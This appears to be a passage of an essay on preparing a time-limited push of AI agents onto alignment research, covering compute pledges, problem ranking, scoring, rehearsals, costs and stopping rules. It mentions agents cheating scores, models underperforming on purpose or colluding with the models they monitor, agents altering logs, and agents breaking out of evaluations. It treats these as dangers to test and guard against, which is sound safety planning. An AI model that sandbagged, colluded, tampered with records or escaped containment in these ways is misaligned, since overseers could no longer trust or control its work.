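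Companies could instead agree on limits and each promise to respect them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A company would not cross a limit until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but warned that pretraining loss has drawbacks as a limit. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

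Cotra would like the transition to take at least ten years and sees no conflict between a pause and a surge, because the surge is how a company would use the time. Cotra would rather move forward slowly, with many small pauses, than stop completely and then restart, because restarting could end in a sudden jump. Cotra thinks it might even be worth making models somewhat more capable first, if the gains were mainly in areas such as defence against disease.

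The 2023 essay objects that a company is unlikely to be able to speed up now and pause later unless it has an explicit plan for stopping that its employees understand and accept. Cotra's many small pauses would require the company to repeatedly make the difficult decision to pause, each time with a more useful model and a competitor close behind. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an international halt, would object more fundamentally that if alignment is still at the stage of alchemy, agents cannot do much with the extra time, and making them a little more capable adds to the danger.

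Larsen and Dean's proposal shows that a company can slow down without a surge. In their example, the share of computing for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. Most of the freed computing goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51% of the total, while other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

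Cotra is right that a surge and a pause are compatible, but a company under pressure has more reason to announce a surge. It can continue with everything else during a surge, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the new agents are doing safety research. If it pauses, it loses money and possibly its lead. If it promises both, the key figure is the share of chips still going to capabilities research.

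## What should a team prepare before the surge?

Even when a company provides the chips it promised, the new agents need work to do on the first day. The agents start within minutes, but a reliable test or a contract with an outside expert can take weeks to set up. Several people have published proposals for preparing such things in advance, but the proposals contain little about how to organize the people involved. The history of earlier surges helps fill that gap.

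### The slow work comes first

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, sketched a timetable for a future project to test whether AI models can work together to sabotage research. The project would take about 42 days, with only about eight hours of work by agents, not counting the tests themselves. Contractors would need six days to check a sample of results, the team would wait ten days for access to an unreleased model, and an AI company would take 14 days to review the findings. A 90-day surge would have room for only two such projects in a row, however many agents it had.

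A safety team inside the company would avoid some of these waits but face others, such as waiting for training runs and managers' approval. It could shorten them by hiring the contractors beforehand and agreeing on who will review what and within how many days.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a 2025 essay by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, lists other work that stays slow even with powerful AI. Improving hardware and physical security can take months or years, as can changing an organization's culture or persuading a company to give up training chips when everyone wants them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra similarly advised specializing now in whatever AI will be worst at during crunch time, with stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment as the main example. For an alignment team, the closest equivalent is probably a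 secure place to run the agents.

A team that is slow to adopt AI could lose years' worth of research progress. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, who imagines one year with AI that makes research three times as fast and another with AI that makes it ten times as fast. Those two years would produce as much research as 13 ordinary ones. Greenblatt thinks safety researchers might lose half the benefit, partly because they need time to fit AI into their work, and would gain about six extra years of progress. He calls even that quite optimistic. Preparation can recover some of the loss, but not the part caused by safety precautions.

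### Which problems should agents get?

The Apollo essay distinguishes pipeline automation, in which agents carry out a procedure people designed, from research automation, in which agents also supply the ideas. Its author doubted that 2025 models could do much research automation. Anthropic's agents have since done some, but pipelines are still easier to prepare, because a team can build one with today's model and switch to the next model on the day it arrives.

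In one of the essay's examples, a team plans to use a new model to monitor other models. Before the new model is ready, the team writes tests for whether it underperforms on purpose, would collude with the models it watches, or is seriously misaligned. When the model arrives, the team first checks for deliberate underperformance, which would make the other results worthless. If the model passes every test, it can start monitoring the same day.

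For research automation, the essay suggests that researchers spend some of their time writing well-defined projects for agents to carry out later. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, another forum essay, gives five questions for ranking them:

| Question | Good candidate | Poor candidate |
|---|---|---|
| How easily can bad work look like progress? | Researchers know what they need to measure | Results look impressive but miss what matters |
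| Can many agents work on it at once? | Separate experiments | One central obstacle holds up everything else |
| Does it contain short tasks? | Tasks that take a person hours | Tasks that take a person weeks |
| How quickly does it help to align superintelligence? | It aims at the cause of the danger | It solves a harder problem than necessary |
| Can AI companies see its value? | Their staff already understand it | Only a few theorists do |

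The essay illustrates the first question with interpretability. A few years ago, researchers could get interesting results by explaining 40 to 60% of some behaviour, although safety might depend on explaining 99% or more. A thousand agents would have produced many such partial results. So a bad answer to the first question should probably rule a problem out, even if the problem does well on the other four. The fifth question has little to do with scientific merit, but a team can't ignore it if its managers control its chips.

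Conceptual problems will come near the bottom of this ranking, even if they matter most. A team could keep a separate list of them and make them easier for AI to work on. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests that better training data, tests and software could make AI useful for broad strategic questions three to six months sooner. In a twelve-month crunch, that would be a quarter to half of the available time.

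### Scores, notes and chips

Wen and colleagues found in April that limiting the agents' submissions was a poor defence against cheating, because it worked only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. It is better to find the flaws in a scoring method before the agents do. One commenter on the Apollo essay suggests paying a bounty to anyone who can raise a score without making the model safer, and giving a scoring method a new version number whenever it changes so that nobody accidentally compares scores from different versions.

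A team needs several benchmarks for each problem, and one more that it hides from the agents. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on a single benchmark, the resulting methods did not generalize.

Agents also need written background. Africa reports that Anthropic's staff attributed the remaining limits on their use of AI to too little context and too few tools, and were building shared documents and tools in response. In the August study, each agent kept a file of what it had tried for its next session to read. The system also froze the agent's description of each method before any results came in, so the agent could not change its reasoning afterwards. A human team could start keeping such records now.

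Cotra suggests that a funder secure computing power by owning chips. The funder could rent them out until crunch time, but it would still need a deal with an AI company to run the latest models on them. A safety team inside the company has the models but no firm claim on the chips. OpenAI's experience suggests a written agreement that states how many chips the team gets each week, what event releases them, and who can refuse. The company can use the chips for other work until that event.

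### Who is in charge, and whom can they call?

As in incident command, a team could name a person for each role in advance, along with a deputy who can take over after a short formal handover. OpenAI's Superalignment team needed such a deputy when it lost Sutskever.

The team will also need outsiders. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), examines a similar need in the US government. Most of the relevant experts work outside government, and even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Security clearances can take longer, and many experts own shares that would create conflicts of interest.

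LawAI makes six recommendations. Agencies should list the AI security skills their staff already have, put outside experts on retainer through "zero-hour" contracts, and get better at hiring. The government should create a new hiring route for private-sector experts and speed up clearances. The most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps of already vetted experts who train together regularly. LawAI thinks this is the only one of the six that might be enough by itself.

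An AI company can hire faster than a government, but a three-month delay would use up an entire 90-day surge. The company should therefore have signed confidentiality agreements, agreed fees and working accounts ready for everyone on its call-up list, and record who else has a claim on each person. LawAI warns that employers may refuse to lend experts in a crisis because they will need those experts themselves.

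For each preparation, the table lists a test of readiness and the source of the idea. The tests are inferences from the history and the experiments.

| Preparation | Ready when | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of problems | Agents can start on the top 20 without asking questions | Proposed in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* and *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* |
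| Tested scoring methods | People and agents have tried to cheat and failed | Proposed in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* |
| Documentation for agents | A fresh agent with only the notes repeats a known result | Inferred from Anthropic's experiments; Africa proposes research infrastructure generally |
| Reserved computing power | The team has taken over the chips for a day | Cotra's proposal for funders, adapted to a company |
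| Roles and deputies | A deputy has run the team for a day | Inferred from incident command |
| Call-up list | Three people on it have logged in and reviewed a result | LawAI's proposal for government, adapted to a company |
| Rehearsals | The team has changed its plan because of one | Proposed by Kwa and LawAI |

### Rehearsing with imaginary agents

In a tabletop exercise, small groups work through a complex scenario under time pressure. Borchers (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, notes that these exercises need much less equipment than technical drills on simulated networks and also suit less technical staff. A surge team needs both, because a tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to stop the agents, but only a technical drill can test whether the agents stop.

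The closest thing to a rehearsal for a surge is a two-hour game that Kwa ran at METR. One manager and two researchers kept their real jobs and priorities but pretended to have AI agents that could complete half of the well-defined tasks that take a person 200 hours. Kwa expected real agents to reach that level in 12 to 18 months. Each half-day of work took 15 minutes to play, and everyone used a shared spreadsheet to record what they and their agents did.

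Most players guessed that they had worked three to five times as fast as usual over the two simulated days, though Kwa warns that this may be optimistic. The problems they ran into are more informative than this guess. Agents carried out ideas as soon as anyone had them, so the players had little reason to try only the best one, and the work became harder to organize. One researcher spent the second day trying to understand what the other players' agents had built. The agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work overnight, but only if somebody had saved a suitable task for them. One player, Tom Cunningham, suggested having agents predict reviewers' comments, so that researchers could fix the obvious faults before asking for a real review.

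Other exercises have simulated emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-hour exercise run four times at the RAND Corporation. Participants played senior US officials facing a cyberattack that turned out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. The participants wanted a detailed response plan, which they thought the country had not done the work to prepare, and a way to analyse AI systems quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that began with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company.

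AI companies hold exercises too. OpenAI confirmed to Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that the companies plan mainly for the political reaction to a catastrophe. None of these exercises covered moving a thousand agents onto alignment research.

In CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a US government series, the second exercise tested a draft of the playbook that officials and companies were going to use. A surge team could similarly test its own plan over a full day, with real agents working on one problem from the list. At noon the lead could leave without warning, and later the team could discover that an agent had been altering its results.

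### Ninety days with 12 researchers and 1,000 agents

Suppose a company starts a 90-day surge with 12 researchers and 1,000 agents that run continuously. At the $22 per agent-hour of Anthropic's April experiment, the cost is

1,000 × 24 × 90 × $22 = $47.5 million

The real figure could be much higher. The $22 an hour covered both the agents and their experiments, but the experiments used models with only 0.5 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In August, running an agent cost about $4 an hour without its experiments. If experiments account for the other $18, and their cost grows in proportion to model size, models ten times as large would raise the rate to $184 an hour and the total to about $400 million. This estimate is rough because the $22 and $4 figures come from different studies. A company's best models are also much larger than that.

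Human researchers are cheap by comparison. Chen and colleagues paid theirs $150 an hour, and at that rate someone who works eight hours a day for all 90 days costs $108,000, about as much as 2.3 agents. Cutting the surge to 900 agents would pay for 44 more people, if the company could find them. That would probably be a good trade because there are so few people to check the work, and it's a strong argument for the call-up list.

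The team might also run out of problems. If five agents work on each problem, as in August, 1,000 agents need 200 problems at once, and Anthropic's study had ten. A team with 20 problems ready could start with 100 agents and add more as it writes new problems and tests its checks. The surge would cost $35.4 million at the April rate if the team ran 100 agents for the first ten days, 300 for the next 20 days and 1,000 for the last 60 days.

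At full size, the team might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Job | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, who sets objectives and can stop any project | 1 | 0 |
| Planning, including the ranked list; deputy to the lead | 1 | 0 |
| Problems with good scores | 2 | 500 |
| Tests of existing methods on larger models | 1 | 200 |
| Conceptual questions and backup approaches | 1 | 100 |
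| Checking, including replication and planted errors | 3 | 180 |
| Measuring how the team uses its agents | 2 | 20 |
| Computing power and security | 1 | 0 |

Some of these people direct 200 agents or more, far above the five or so recommended under incident command, so one agent on each problem would have to report for the others. All 12 researchers would still spend half their day reading results, and even then they could read only about a tenth of them.

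The team could meet twice a day, as the players did in METR's game. In the morning it would read the overnight results and set the day's questions. In the evening it would give the agents long tasks that can be scored reliably, since about two thirds of the agents' working hours come after the researchers have gone home. Once a week the lead would move agents between projects.

Each agent on a problem would start with a different vague suggestion, as in April. Human starting ideas made no difference in August, so the team could leave the suggestions out for some problems and compare the results.

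The two people who measure how the team uses its agents would make that comparison. They would work like the wartime operations researchers, with access to all the records but no authority over the projects. They might find agents concentrated on easy problems, much as Coastal Command's aircraft spent most of their time close to shore. Twenty agents could help them read the logs. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, so the basic technique exists.

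### When to stop

The team should write its stopping conditions before the first day, while nobody has a favourite project to defend. These are inferences from the history, with invented thresholds:

- If an agent leaves its test environment or alters a log, its whole group stops and the team preserves the records.
- If the checkers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors in a week, the number of agents halves until they do better.
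- If a model does much worse on safety research than on other research of similar difficulty, the team uses only those of its results that people can check fully.
- If a project goes two weeks without a gain on its hidden test, its agents move elsewhere.
- On day 90 the surge ends, unless the lead and someone from outside the team both agree to renew it.

The first and third conditions have already come up in practice. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) describes agents breaking out of evaluations and reaching real systems in the summer of 2026. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Verma also argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. A stopping condition is useless if nobody notices that the agents have met it, so the team should test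 its alarms in rehearsals.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* applies the same idea to funding. A funder gives a new organization $2.5 million, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a final series of runs. Each run costs twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000. If safety improves predictably with spending, the funder pays for larger runs. If it doesn't, the organization closes or tries again with a similar budget.

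### Is it too early to plan?

Plans may be obsolete by the time anyone needs them. The Apollo essay concedes that AI systems as good as the best human researchers will probably supersede almost all of this preparation. It still argues for a head start of a few months or years, so that each model can help make the next one safer. Even Kwa's idea for a game about the next quarter came with a warning that it might be out of date before METR could play it.

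A team should spend most of its effort on preparations that don't depend on a particular model, such as an agreement about chips, a hidden test set or a habit of handing over command. Instructions written for one model may be useless for the next. The team should also improve its present way of working instead of designing an ideal laboratory for agents that don't exist yet.

Another objection is that detailed plans hold agents back, as fixed workflows did in Anthropic's development runs before the April experiment. But the August agents did well despite compulsory checks before every training run. Telling agents how to think through a problem may do more harm than requiring them to check their work at fixed points. Nobody has compared the two directly. For now, a plan should specify the question, the score and the permissions, and leave the method to the agents.

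Preparation can also become an excuse for delay. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* raises the suspicion that people who expect most safety work to happen in crunch time may just be short of ideas now. The best protection is to start using the preparations immediately. Cotra suggested that organizations repeatedly test whether AI can do their work. A safety team could give the top problem on its list to current agents every month, which would produce some research and reveal faults in the scores and notes.

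A commenter on the Apollo essay objects that if agents speed up experiments while theory stays slow, a company may start recursive self-improvement without any framework that would hold for a superintelligence. No drill can test for that. A team can't schedule a theoretical breakthrough for a set date, but it can keep funding conceptual work and refuse to count progress on scored problems as evidence that the rest is solved.
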